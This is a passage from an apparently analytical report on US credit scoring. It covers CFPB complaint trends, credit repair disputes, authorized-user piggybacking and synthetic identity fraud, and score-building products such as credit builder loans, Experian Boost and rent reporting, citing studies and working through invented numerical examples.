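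Based on 2020 census populations, the CFPB received about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents in Georgia in 2025, and about 150 in Vermont. Credit files in Georgia are unlikely to be wrong 29 times as often, even though debts in collection are more common in the South and more collections mean more mistakes. Advertising by credit repair firms, and word of mouth about what works, probably account for much of the gap.

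The two sides disagree most about how many complaints come from such firms. Experian has argued that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate. Wu told Congress that the CFPB's data disprove this, since companies had flagged only 10 percent of credit reporting complaints as possibly coming from an unauthorized third party. But that 10 percent covers every complaint that companies returned without a substantive answer, mostly because they suspected fraud. They blamed an unauthorized third party for only 63,200 complaints in 2025, about 1 percent of those they received.

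The lower figure does not necessarily strengthen Wu's case, because companies can flag only what they detect, and they may not detect a firm that files under its client's name. The CFPB also stops some complaints before companies see them. Of the complaints against the bureaus that it held back in 2024 and early 2025, it attributed most to third parties who had concealed their role. But both the agency and a House subcommittee have found that the bureaus' own methods of spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss genuine complaints. The true share is somewhere between 1 percent and Experian's "vast majority", and the published data do not narrow the range much further.

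The outcome of a complaint depended heavily on which bureau received it. According to the CFPB, the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, which usually means a change to the file, up from 1.3 million in 2024. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025, so nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. TransUnion's rate also fell by about half between the summer and October of 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding order to improve its handling of disputes, had no similar decline. ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, while TransUnion cites a new process for complaints from third parties.

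If a person disputes the same entry with Equifax and Experian, and only Equifax deletes it, then either Equifax deleted a true entry or Experian kept a false one.

### What the CFPB changed in 2026

On February 4, 2026, the CFPB began showing people warning notices before they could file a complaint, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The notices told people not to complain about a credit report unless they had already disputed the entry with the bureau. The bureaus' trade association had asked for such a notice the month before, along with two-factor authentication and limits on bots, National Mortgage News reported in *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*.

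On June 24 the CFPB announced further changes. People who create an account must now verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone who files for someone else must disclose it. A new manual defines what counts as relief. Companies had been using different definitions, so the figures of 1.3 and 2.1 million are somewhat uncertain. The agency was also considering whether to let bureaus send back complaints from people who had not disputed first, and planned to check postal addresses. It said it was acting because abuse of the system delayed legitimate complaints. In August it announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which it called "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", as Jacobs (2026) reported in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*.

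Consumer advocates objected to nearly all of this. The National Consumer Law Center, in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, complained that the agency had neither offered evidence of widespread abuse nor explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate concern. The growth in complaints is some evidence of abuse, but the second objection is serious. Wu had already argued, in a National Consumer Law Center (2026) press release, that the law that created the CFPB does not require people to go to the bureaus first. After the August decision, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) published a response from Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG, who argued that companies fix problems because complaints are public.

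The rule about disputing first also depends on conflicting records. About 90 percent of consumers with this kind of complaint tell the CFPB that they have already disputed the entry with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37 percent of them and TransUnion for about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was usually higher than the consumers' own. Either many consumers are wrong about whether they filed a dispute, or some of the bureaus' records are wrong. In 2022 the CFPB concluded that the companies would not be reliable judges of whether a consumer had disputed first.

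News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (November 2026) found that complaints from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut had grown by 29 percent in a year, while the number of consumers getting relief had fallen by 17 percent. These figures cover all financial products and do not show whether companies were turning away more false claims or more honest ones.

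### Two kinds of mistake

A bureau can make two kinds of error when someone disputes an entry. Its false-deletion rate is the share of disputed true entries that it removes, and its false-retention rate is the share of disputed false entries that it keeps. The bureaus publish neither rate, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a bureau receives 1,000 disputes, 400 about false entries and 600 about true ones. It can follow a lenient policy and delete whenever there is doubt, or a strict policy and delete only on strong evidence. It could also investigate each dispute thoroughly, which costs more. Credit repair firms then send another 9,000 disputes, all about true entries.

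| Policy | False-deletion rate | False-retention rate | Mistakes in the first 1,000 disputes | Mistakes in all 10,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 10% | 180 + 40 = 220 | 2,880 + 40 = 2,920 |
| Strict | 5% | 50% | 30 + 200 = 230 | 480 + 200 = 680 |
| Thorough | 5% | 10% | 30 + 40 = 70 | 480 + 40 = 520 |

Before the flood, the lenient and strict policies produce about the same number of mistakes. Afterwards the lenient policy produces more than four times as many, so a bureau that only wanted fewer mistakes would become strict. An honest person's risk of being stuck with a false entry would then rise from 10 to 50 percent, even though their dispute was as good as before.

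Whether the bureau should become strict depends on how bad each mistake is. A wrongly deleted debt makes one lender's estimate of one borrower a little too rosy, and the lender can spread the loss over all its customers. A wrongly kept debt may cost someone a house. With the numbers above, the strict policy is better after the flood only if a false retention does less than 15 times as much harm as a false deletion. Before the flood, the dividing line was at about one. (The same weighing arises when an AI developer appeals against an audit finding.)

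Thorough investigation leads to the fewest mistakes in both cases, but the bureau and the furnisher would have to pay for it, and most of their customers are not the people who file disputes. Every letter a clinic sends adds to the expense.

The other option is to discourage false disputes, which works best when the hurdle burdens abusers more than honest people. Asking for a phone number does this fairly well. It takes most people a minute, while a firm that files for thousands of clients must either find thousands of numbers or get its clients to take part. However, it puts people without a mobile phone at a disadvantage. Requiring people to dispute with the bureau first works less well, because it can add a month or more to the process. A home buyer with a closing date may not have that long, whereas a credit repair clinic that charges by the month loses nothing by waiting.

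## Renting and inheriting another person's credit history

Unlike credit repair, which removes bad entries from a credit file, piggybacking adds good ones by making someone an authorized user on another person's card. These entries are all accurate, because the card exists, its owner has paid on time, and the bank has added the new user. A lender that feels misled cannot point to a false statement in the file.

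Being added to another person's card can raise a score substantially. Maria, who was using 92 percent of her card limit, scored 580 on the invented scorecard. If a stranger adds her to a 20-year-old card with a $15,000 limit and a balance close to zero, the age of her oldest account moves into the top band, which adds 30 points. Her $4,600 debt falls to 23 percent of her combined limits, which adds another 100. Her score rises to 710, although she owes the same amount as before.

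### A rule for wives

In the 1970s, women complained to the Federal Reserve Board that they could not get credit because lenders reported couples' shared accounts only in the husband's name. The Board addressed the problem in 1975 in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. According to Avery and colleagues, when one spouse is an authorized user of the other's account, the regulation requires a lender that reports the account to report it for both. A lender that uses credit history to assess a married applicant must also consider these shared accounts when the information is available.

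The Board had other reasons. Some states hold one spouse liable for the other's debts, so the Board thought a spouse should have the "benefit or burden" of the account's history. It also found that a spouse who was only an authorized user often did as much as the account holder to keep up the payments.

The rule covers spouses, but lenders generally reported every authorized user without marking which ones were married to the account holder, which Regulation B allows. Scoring companies had to count spouses' accounts but could not identify them, so they counted everyone's. FICO traditionally gave an authorized user's account the same weight as the person's own accounts. The bureaus also attach the account's full history, no matter when the user joined. This takes a few weeks, according to *Credit Piggybacking Fraud*, an article in the trade magazine Builder.

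Lenders could have closed the gap by marking which authorized users were spouses, but they would have had to ask cardholders about their relationships and check the answers. A score that counted only spouses would also have shut out children, whom many parents add to a card to help them start a credit record. Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* recommends this as a first step toward getting a card of one's own. The CFPB's *Becoming Credit Visible* found that 9.6 percent of credit records began when the consumer became an authorized user, though this was notably less common in lower-income neighborhoods.

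The original problem has shrunk. In the Board's 2003 data, married women had an average of 16.69 accounts as sole or joint holders, and married men had 16.72. Avery and colleagues think this may be because the law worked, in which case the figures are a weak argument for dropping the rule.

### The rental market

In 2007 companies began to match people who had poor credit records with strangers who had good ones. According to industry sources, a customer paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with limits above $50,000. The customer did not get the card, but the cardholder still took a risk. A customer who persuaded the bank to send one could legally spend on it and leave the cardholder with the debt.

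Mortgage lenders had the most to lose. In November 2007 the rating agency Fitch reported finding authorized-user accounts in the files of borrowers who had defaulted despite high FICO scores. Fitch treated these accounts as a sign of careless lending. Fair Isaac first tried to drop such accounts from its score, then gave them less weight instead. Builder reported that the trade in these accounts was legal in nearly all states, though prosecutors have since pursued some sellers.

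The best available estimate of the market's size comes from *Authorized user marketplaces*, by SentiLink, which has an interest in the result because it sells fraud detection to lenders. SentiLink puts the number of purchased tradelines at about 600,000 and finds at least 112 significant marketplaces or brokers. Buyers had an average of two purchased tradelines each, which implies about 300,000 buyers. SentiLink also finds at least one authorized-user account on 21 percent of credit reports. If about 225 million people have credit files, that is some 47 million people, so roughly one authorized user in 150 has bought a tradeline.

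SentiLink can count only the purchases it recognizes. It advises lenders to look for the same account on different people's reports by comparing details such as the credit limit and the highest balance, and then to judge whether those people have a legitimate relationship. Lenders may mistake a stepchild with a different surname and address for a stranger, or assume that two strangers are related because they share a common surname.

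### One excellent account in 232,467 files

Avery and colleagues could not identify rented accounts in their data, so they simulated renting one. They added the same authorized-user account to each of the 232,467 credit records in the Board's sample that had enough information for a score. The account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit were at the 90th percentile for real accounts, so the simulated gain is close to the most a buyer could expect.

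They then scored every file again with the Board's own model, which gives percentile scores from 0 to 100. A score of 25 means that a quarter of the population scores the same or lower. One point equals roughly five FICO points, so the average gain of 6.9 points was about 35 on the FICO scale.

Lenders sort borrowers by score into four classes, subprime, near-prime, prime and super-prime, and charge them accordingly. The last column of the table shows the share of subprime borrowers who moved into a higher class because of the extra account.

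| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 27.9% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43.0% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50.4% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 53.7 | 3.5 | 18.6% |
| No delinquencies in past two years | 61.5 | 7.1 | 65.7% |
| Two or more delinquencies in past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 7.9% |

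The average score of people with thin files, meaning two or fewer accounts, rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Nearly all the subprime borrowers who moved up became near-prime. More than a third of near-prime borrowers also moved up, almost all of them to prime.

An extra account helps someone with little credit history much more than someone with a bad one. On the scorecard, it can raise the age of the oldest account, lower utilization and add to a thin file, but it does not erase a late payment on another account. A subprime borrower with several recent delinquencies who paid $1,500 for a rented account would usually have remained subprime. Credit repair mainly helps people with late payments, because it works by getting those payments deleted from their files.

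Avery and colleagues also published the average gain at each starting score. The gain is largest, about 12.7 points, for people who start near 43. It is only 4.5 points for people who start near 24, about where subprime ends and near-prime begins. Above about 95, the extra account lowers the score slightly. About 1 percent of people lost more than 2.5 points, mainly because the account moved them from the thin-file scorecard to one that gave their past problems more weight. Because the gain varies so much, a lender could not correct for piggybacking by subtracting the same number of points from everyone, as it could if the trick inflated every file equally, the case Gamba and Hennessy describe.

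Becoming an authorized user on someone else's card does not always raise a person's score. LendingTree's *Becoming an Authorized User Won't Always Boost Your Credit Score* followed about 5,000 people with scores between 620 and 659 who became authorized users in the winter of 2024–25. Their average score fell by 18 points, from 639 the month before they joined to 621 three months after. LendingTree points to utilization, the share of a credit limit in use. Among people whose utilization rose, scores fell by 34 points, and the cards they joined had an average of 52.6 percent of their limits in use.

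This probably exaggerates the harm, because LendingTree had no comparison group. In the group whose utilization rose, total balances grew by $4,931, but the average card they joined carried only $1,709, so most of the new debt must have come from elsewhere or from new spending on the shared card. Some people may become authorized users because they are short of money, and their scores would have fallen anyway.

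### Whether these accounts help a score predict

Avery and colleagues also tested how well a credit-scoring model would work without authorized-user accounts. They recalculated every characteristic without those accounts and refitted the model. They then used payments through the end of 2004 to compare how well the two versions ranked people who had opened new accounts of their own in the second half of 2003.

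The main measure was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is higher when a score separates bad borrowers from good ones more clearly. The original model had a KS of 57.1. A lender would see that gap if, for example, its best cut-off turned away 72.1 percent of bad borrowers and 15 percent of good ones. Without authorized-user accounts the KS was 57.0, so the accounts made hardly any difference overall.

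They made more difference within some groups.

| Group | KS with authorized-user accounts | KS without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts of their own | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Married | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Single | 52.9 | 53.9 |

The accounts helped the model rank married people and made it slightly worse at ranking single people. This is the expected result if a spouse's payments reveal more about a household than other people's payments do, and it fits the Board's reasoning in 1975. But the differences are small, the study gives no margins of error for them, and the results for groups with few accounts go in opposite directions.

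A bigger limitation is that the credit files are from 2003, four years before the rental companies appeared, so they cover accounts that people shared for their own reasons, mostly within families. The result shows that dropping those accounts would make scores only slightly less accurate, but it cannot show how much renting has reduced accuracy since.

### Young people who start with a parent's history

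More recently, researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analyzed 16 years of credit data and called the advantage that young adults get from relatives' cards "nepo credit" (Money, 2026). About 16 percent of 21-year-olds are authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010. Authorized users scored about 30 points higher than others their age, and the gain ranged from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been authorized users.

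Avery and colleagues found similar results for real accounts. For people whose own oldest account was less than two years old, existing authorized-user accounts added an average of 5.1 points on the Board's scale, or about 25 FICO points. The two studies used different methods and mostly different years, so their agreement makes a gain of roughly that size fairly credible.

Lenders acted on the higher scores. Authorized users were 2.7 percentage points more likely than other young borrowers to be approved for a car loan, and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimated that a score 30 points higher saves about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year, $350,000 mortgage, and about $340 on a five-year, $25,000 car loan. A home buyer would therefore save several times what it cost to rent an account in 2007, but a car buyer would lose money unless the extra points turned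 a refusal into an approval.

The researchers compared authorized users with people who had started with the same score without borrowed credit history. The authorized users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. For those with long borrowed histories, the gap was 1.7 to 1.9 points. If 5 percent of the comparison group fell that far behind, a gap of 1.7 points would make serious delinquency about a third more common among authorized users with long borrowed histories.

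Family background probably doesn't explain this. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* describes research in which, among people with a score of 650, those from low-income families were 13 percentage points more likely than those from high-income families to fall 90 days behind within four years. Authorized users come more often from better-off neighborhoods, so they should have repaid better than others with the same score, but they repaid worse.

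The evidence on how long the advantage lasts is mixed. In the Rice–Wisconsin data, the authorized users' scores fell after a few years to a level that matched their actual risk, but by then some already had a house or a car. *Born to Be (Sub)Prime* (Bach, Campa and colleagues, 2023) found that young people who inherit their parents' credit histories start with higher scores, that these first scores are very persistent, and that the inherited history affects later borrowing only through the first score. Both studies could be right if part of the advantage fades while repaying the early loans on time preserves the rest.

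### How the same account can inform and mislead

Authorized-user accounts slightly improved the Board's model, but in the Rice–Wisconsin study they led lenders to overrate young people. A hypothetical group of 10,000 applicants illustrates how both can happen. Their files are identical except that some include an authorized-user account. The model's data show whether an applicant has such an account, but not the reason for it.

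| Applicants | Number | Actually go bad | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not authorized users | 7,000 | 1,400 (20%) | 20% |
| On a relative's card | 2,900 | 290 (10%) | 10.7% |
| On a stranger's card, for a fee | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10.7% |

Of the 3,000 authorized users, 320 go bad, so the model gives each of them a 10.7 percent risk. Without this information, it would give all 10,000 applicants a 17.2 percent risk and could not rank them. Adding it raises the KS from zero to about 14. Any model builder would keep the characteristic, and it would pass a test on a hold-out sample. But a lender that sets its interest rate for a 10.7 percent risk will lose money on the renters, who go bad at almost three times that rate.

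Even if the number of renters rose tenfold, to 1,000, the characteristic would still work, because about 15 percent of authorized users would go bad, against 20 percent of everyone else. It would become useless only when there were as many renters as relatives. If only one authorized user in 150 is a renter, as SentiLink's figures suggest, renters will barely change the KS for the whole population. To find the problem, a lender has to pick out a group it suspects and compare the group's predicted and actual defaults, as the Rice–Wisconsin researchers did with young authorized users.

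The score could overrate people in that study even if none of them had paid a stranger. The points a scorecard gives for an old account are based mainly on people who opened one long ago and have managed it ever since. A 21-year-old on her mother's card gets the same points, although her mother managed the account. The card is still some evidence that the daughter will repay, because a mother who pays on time may have taught her to do the same or may help with a missed payment. But it is weaker evidence than the points imply. Avery and colleagues suggest studying models that keep these accounts but treat them separately from a person's own. Such a model could give them fewer points, but a renter would still get as many as a daughter.

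### People who do not exist

Some authorized users are synthetic identities, invented people often built from a real Social Security number, such as a child's, and a made-up name and date of birth. The fraudster first applies for credit in the new name. The lender asks a credit bureau for a file, finds none and refuses, but the application can lead the bureau to create one.

A nearly empty credit file is of little use to a fraudster, so the fraudster buys it a credit history. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry from a company that sells identity checks, calls this a standard technique for "maturing" synthetic identities. The Board's simulation suggests that it works because thin files gain the most from an added account and an invented person has no late payments to lower the score.

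The fraudster then opens cards in the invented name, pays on time for months while the banks raise the limits, spends up to every limit, and disappears. If two rented accounts cost $3,000 and the identity ends up with three cards, each with an $8,000 limit, the fraudster makes $21,000, less a few months of payments. An honest renter would need a large mortgage to gain as much, so fraudsters can afford to pay more than anyone else for a good account.

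Losses from invented identities are hard to total because there is no victim to complain about the debt, as there eventually is when a thief uses a real person's identity. The lender sees a customer with a decent score who stopped paying, and may write off the balance as ordinary bad debt. Any estimate of the total therefore depends on a guess about how many of the defaulters were invented.

This fraud can also lower the scores of honest authorized users. When a scoring company next fits its model, its sample includes the fictitious borrowers as people who had an old authorized-user account and defaulted. If there are enough of them, the new model gives fewer points for such accounts, and a student on a parent's card loses points.

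Jason Kratovil, who handles public policy for SentiLink, doubts that abusive piggybacking will become illegal soon and wants lenders themselves to filter out fraudsters. Among other checks, he recommends a form that lets a lender confirm an applicant's income with the Internal Revenue Service. This works because it uses evidence from outside the credit file, and an invented person is unlikely to have a tax record. But mortgage lenders, who examine income anyway, can add such a check more easily than a card company that approves online applications in a minute or two.

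## Products that raise scores, and whether they show better credit

Borrowers can also raise their scores without using anyone else's credit history, and banks and advice websites openly recommend several ways to do it. Some of these methods make a person a better risk, and some only change what the file shows on one day. Others add true information about a person whom the score underrated, which isn't quite gaming or improvement. For example, when a landlord reports that a tenant who has never borrowed has paid rent on time for ten years, the tenant is no better a risk than before, but the score becomes more accurate.

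| Method | What changes in the file | Score categories it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a card before the statement date | A lower balance on one existing account | Amounts owed |
| Secured card | A new card account, marked as secured | Payment history, amounts owed, length of history |
| Credit builder loan | A new account that looks like an ordinary installment loan | Payment history, credit mix |
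| Experian Boost | On-time household bills, in Experian's file only | Payment history |
| Rent reporting | A rent account | Payment history, with small effects on credit mix and length of history |

### Paying a card early

Card issuers usually send the bureaus the balance on the monthly statement, even if the customer pays it in full two weeks later. Two invented cardholders, Ana and Ben, each have a $5,000 limit. Ana charges $4,600 of work travel every month and always pays it off. Ben has owed $4,600 for a year. Both files show 92 percent utilization, which earns 110 points on the invented scorecard.

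If Ana pays $4,500 a few days before the statement date, her file shows a balance of $100 and she gains 100 points. Ben can gain the same 100 points by borrowing $2,200 from his brother to bring his card down to 48 percent of its limit, then returning the money once the lender has checked his score. The payments make Ana's score more accurate and Ben's less accurate.

The balance a lender sees also depends on the bureau. Banks report to the bureaus at different times, so one bureau's file can show a high balance on a card that another's shows as paid off, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Credit Reporting Shake-Up Sparks Concern Across Mortgage Ecosystem*.

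Utilization can fall while debt grows. FICO (2026) reports that average card balances rose 3.8 percent in the year to April 2026, to $7,793, while utilization fell from 35.5 to 35.2 percent because banks raised credit limits faster than balances grew.

*Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) tested whether people whose scores rise shortly before they borrow are better risks. It compared people who bought a first home between 2000 and 2012, using the New York Fed's sample of credit files. Some had moved up into a higher score band during the year before the purchase, and others had been in that band all along. Under the "good citizen" hypothesis, the first group had truly improved, so both groups should have repaid equally well. If the first group had only had "cosmetic surgery", it should have repaid less well.

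Buyers who had just moved up a band did worse than others in the same band. In the subprime band, 32.6 percent of those who had just moved up fell at least 90 days behind on some account within a year, compared with 24.4 percent of the others. After four years the figures were 58.0 and 48.7 percent. People who have just crossed a cut-off tend to be near the bottom of their new band, so these raw gaps are probably too large, but a gap remained after the researchers controlled for score.

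Scores drift up and down, so some of these buyers may have bought when their scores happened to be high, and such buyers will tend to look worse later. Hu and colleagues take no firm position on how much of the effect came from buyers who pushed up their scores and how much from buyers who waited for a good moment. They do show that the gap was wider where house prices had recently risen fastest and people had most reason to hurry. Buyers in those places were also more likely to raise their scores by methods that leave their debts unchanged, and less likely to pay debts down. The cause hardly matters to the lender. Hu and colleagues roughly estimate that these buyers cost the other borrowers in a band $7,100 to $11,200 over the life of a $100,000 mortgage.

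### Borrowing in order to repay

One of the three researchers arrived in the United States with almost no credit history, and his real estate agent told him to borrow against his old car. Three one-month loans of $5,000 raised his score by more than 140 points, to 745. Anyone can repay such a loan by leaving the money untouched for a month, so the loans were little evidence that he could keep up with a mortgage.

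Two common products apply the same idea on a smaller scale. With a secured card, the customer leaves a deposit that the bank keeps if the bill goes unpaid. The account ages and builds a payment record, and its limit lowers utilization as long as the balance stays small. Paying the bill every month takes some discipline, so the record is evidence that the customer repays debts, though only small ones. The bureaus mark the account as secured, so a lender can give it less weight.

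With a credit builder loan, the customer pays first and receives the money afterwards. At the St. Louis Community Credit Union, the lender put $600 into a locked account. The customer made 12 monthly payments of about $54, and after each one the credit union released $50. A customer who never missed a payment paid about $648 in total, got $600 back, and had a year of on-time payments on file. The credit union had little risk of losing money, so it did not check applicants' credit reports. If a payment was 30 days late, it reported the delinquency, paid off the loan from the locked account and closed it. The late payment stayed on the customer's record for seven years.

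*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized experiment with 1,531 members of this credit union who had said they were interested in the loan. Staff encouraged 789 of them to open one on the spot and told the other 742 to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education first. Only six people started the course, and staff often waived it, but the extra step put many people off. Within 18 months, 30 percent of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12 percent of the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, any later difference between their scores had to come from the loan, apart from random variation.

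On average there was no clear difference in scores. Over the 18 months, the scores of people in the first group were an estimated 1.9 points lower than they would otherwise have been, with a standard error of 2.7. The offer also did not make people noticeably more likely to have a score. About 40 percent of those who took the loan paid more than 30 days late at least once.

The average combined two opposite effects. Burke and colleagues used a machine-learning method to search for groups that responded differently, and the responses differed most clearly by how much installment debt (car loans, student loans and the like) people already had. After six months, the offer had raised scores by 15 points in the third of the sample with the least installment debt and lowered them by 17 points in the third with the most. Both effects were slightly smaller after a year, and there was no sign of a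 split after 18 months. These figures average over everyone who got the easier offer, most of whom never took the loan. For people in the low-debt group who took the loan because of the offer, they estimated a gain of 70 to 80 points.

Where scores fell, it was mostly because people who already had installment loans fell further behind on them once they had the new payment to make. Most members of the sample had less than $54 in their credit union accounts when the study began, so even a payment that was almost entirely returned within minutes may have been hard to make. The product made some people worse credit risks and their scores fell accordingly, so this was neither gaming nor improvement.

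The gains are harder to judge. The offer did not make people with little installment debt more likely to pay their debts on time overall, but it made them more likely to have both a card and an installment loan open, which the FICO formula rewards. Part of their gain therefore seems to have come from a savings plan that appeared as a loan in their credit files.

### Who chooses the loan

People who took the loan saw their scores rise by 11 points relative to those who did not. Burke and colleagues conclude that the loan itself had no average effect, and that the difference arose because people whose credit was already improving were more likely to sign up. A provider could still advertise the 11-point figure, and many do advertise before-and-after comparisons.

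This conclusion is uncertain because the share of people who took the loan was only 18 percentage points higher in the first group. That makes the uncertainty about the loan's effect on the people persuaded by the easier offer more than five times as large as the uncertainty about the offer's effect. For the average person in this group, the data could fit anything from a loss of 40 points to a gain of nearly 20. The best estimate is a small loss, which supports the researchers' reading, but the experiment cannot rule out that the loan produced all 11 points.

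If they are right, a lender would like to know who has taken a credit builder loan, but the credit file doesn't show it. The bureaus list the account as a standard installment loan, and lenders often treat a new loan of that kind as a sign of higher risk. Suppose that, among people with a score of 560, 30 percent of those who take an ordinary loan go bad, but only 20 percent of those who take a credit builder loan do. If nine in ten new loans are ordinary, a model that cannot tell the two apart will put everyone's risk at 29 percent, which is too high for the people whose credit is recovering. Burke and colleagues recommend that the bureaus report credit builder loans as a separate category, as they already do with secured cards, which would let lenders distinguish them from ordinary loans.

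The label would work only as long as the same kind of people kept signing up. The loan cost $48 in fees over a year, so if lenders began to reward the label, people who were not recovering could buy it cheaply. Burke and colleagues call this kind of change in who signs up the biggest open question about applying their results more widely. They also measured recovery by later credit scores, which the loan itself can affect, and could not tell whether the loan makes scores better or worse at predicting default. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported suggestive evidence that it makes scores less predictive in some cases.

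### What a second card reveals

A new account can also be informative because of who granted it. In *Building Credit Histories*, Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones (2026) studied a million TransUnion files from 2014 to 2017, half of them belonging to people whose oldest account was at most six months old. Among these new borrowers, total limits on existing cards grew by 142.6 percent in a year for those who opened another card and by 22.6 percent for those who did not. Among established borrowers, limits on existing cards grew by 5.8 percent for those who opened another card and shrank by 2.6 percent for the rest.

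The first bank raised its limit at almost the same time the new card appeared in the file, before the customer could have built up any record of paying it. Kovrijnykh and colleagues infer that each bank has private information about a customer and learns something from another bank's decision to lend. If customers had instead asked both banks for more credit because they needed it, they should have been using up their limits, but their unused credit grew just as fast. The researchers find it harder to rule out that banks are competing to issue the card the customer uses most.

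The repayment data also fit their account. People who opened another card were more likely to become delinquent later, but among them, those with larger limits on the new card were less likely to fall behind. Building a credit history this way is different from raising a score, and may even lower the score, because the customer can now run up more debt.

The second card is good evidence because a bank that stood to lose money chose to issue it. A credit builder loan involves no such judgment because the lender holds the money in a locked account, so we can learn only from the customer's decision to apply and the payments that follow.

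### Household bills

Experian Boost, launched in 2019, lets people add bills that are not debts to their Experian credit file. The user connects a bank account or card, Experian looks for payments to phone companies, utilities and streaming services, and the user confirms which accounts to add (Experian, 2023). The service is free and affects only Experian's file, so a lender that checks only TransUnion does not see the added bills.

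The figures on its effects come from Experian. About two years after the launch, Experian reported that FICO scores had gone up for 60 percent of users, with an average increase of 12 points. For those who started at 579 or below, the average was 22 points. Of the users who had too little data for a score, 47 percent got one. More recently, Experian's Jeff Softley said that over 14 million people had connected an account and that the average increase was 13 points.

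Boost changes a score at once, so comparing scores before and after is a fair way to measure its effect. Testing whether the higher score is more accurate would require comparing later defaults among people with the same score, as the Rice–Wisconsin researchers did for authorized users. Experian's figures include no such comparison.

The payments that Boost adds should carry some useful information, because a person who pays the electricity bill on time probably pays other bills too. But Boost adds on-time payments, and the user picks the accounts, so someone who has paid one phone company punctually and left another unpaid can add the first and leave out the second. Data from a whole bank account leave less room for this, since they also show overdrafts and low balances. FICO's UltraFICO score uses such data with the customer's permission. FICO says that it would be higher than the ordinary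 score for about 79 percent of people who have serious blemishes on file but a favorable cash-flow history. That group excludes everyone whose bank account looks bad, so the figure shows how the score treats a favorable history but not how common such histories are.

### Rent

Rent is many people's largest monthly payment, but the main credit scores ignored it until the mid-2010s. Newer versions count it, including the two new mortgage models. PYMNTS's *TransUnion Says More Rent Payments Being Reported to Credit Reporting Agencies* (2025) cites TransUnion's estimate that the share of consumers whose rent payments are reported to the bureaus rose from 11 to 13 percent between 2024 and 2025. The share of property managers reporting payments fell from 48 to 44 percent over the same year, so more renters may be arranging the reporting themselves.

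A rent account mainly affects payment history. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) explains that it helps most when a person has little credit history. It can give a score to someone who had none. To produce a score, FICO needs an account at least six months old, while VantageScore needs only one month. For a person with old credit cards, a recent rent account may lower the average age of their accounts and reduce their score by a few points.

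Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to estimate who would gain. About 43 percent of renters probably had a low score or none and had not fallen behind on rent, so they could gain a lot. Another 17 percent also had a low score or none but had fallen behind, so they could gain a little or lose. The other 40 percent would see little change. These are upper limits, because Toh inferred how thick people's files were from how they rated their own scores, and some low scores come from long, bad records.

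The best evidence on the effects of reporting rent payments comes from a randomized trial by the Urban Institute with 269 tenants of subsidized housing. *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) summarizes the results. Reporting made tenants 12 percentage points more likely to have a score, and it appeared to make them 25 percent more likely to reach a near-prime score. The trial was small and short, and pandemic aid to renters may have affected the results.

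Companies and housing providers report better results. TransUnion says that every resident in its own analysis who began without a score had one after a year of reporting. Multi-Housing News's *Unlocking Financial Mobility Through Rent Reporting* says that 63 percent of the NHP Foundation's tenants who enrolled with the reporting company Esusu improved their scores, with an average increase of 51 points. The foundation is a housing nonprofit. Neither result comes with a comparison group, and scores can change substantially in a year without any help. In the St. Louis experiment, nearly half the people who began without a score had one 18 months later, whichever group they were in.

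Whether a higher score from rent reporting shows better credit depends largely on whether landlords report late payments. Federal agencies and several states favor positive-only reporting, which omits late payments, and California requires many landlords to offer it. In Toh's data, 716 of every 1,000 renters with low scores or none had kept up with their rent and 284 had not. Those 284 can also gain from positive-only reporting, though probably less, since they have fewer on-time payments to report. Under full-file reporting, which includes late payments, some of them would lose points. Full-file data should therefore separate the two groups better, so a lender would prefer it.

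The case against full-file reporting is that a missed payment does not always mean a borrower is a poor credit risk. Wu opposes a bill in Congress, H.R. 5402, that would override state limits on the reporting of rent and utility payments. In Massachusetts, utilities may not cut off low-income households whose members are elderly or disabled. A family there can fall behind on a winter heating bill, as the law intends, and catch up later. If the utility reported the late payments, the family might go without heat to protect its score. Wu adds that the bill could override California's positive-only rule. A compromise would be to let renters choose full-file reporting, but mostly those who pay on time would choose it, and lenders might soon hold it against renters who did not.

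## How lenders adapt to the scores

Lenders, like borrowers, respond to credit scores. They also supply most of the data used to calculate the scores, so they can change what a score means even when borrowers do nothing.

### Card payments that left the file

A lender that reports a credit card to the bureaus has to include the balance, the limit and any late payments, but not how much the customer paid. Ana and Ben, the cardholders who each owe $4,600 on every statement, show why that amount matters. Suppose Ana pays her whole bill each month and Ben pays $100. A rival bank that knows the payments can work out two things about each of them:

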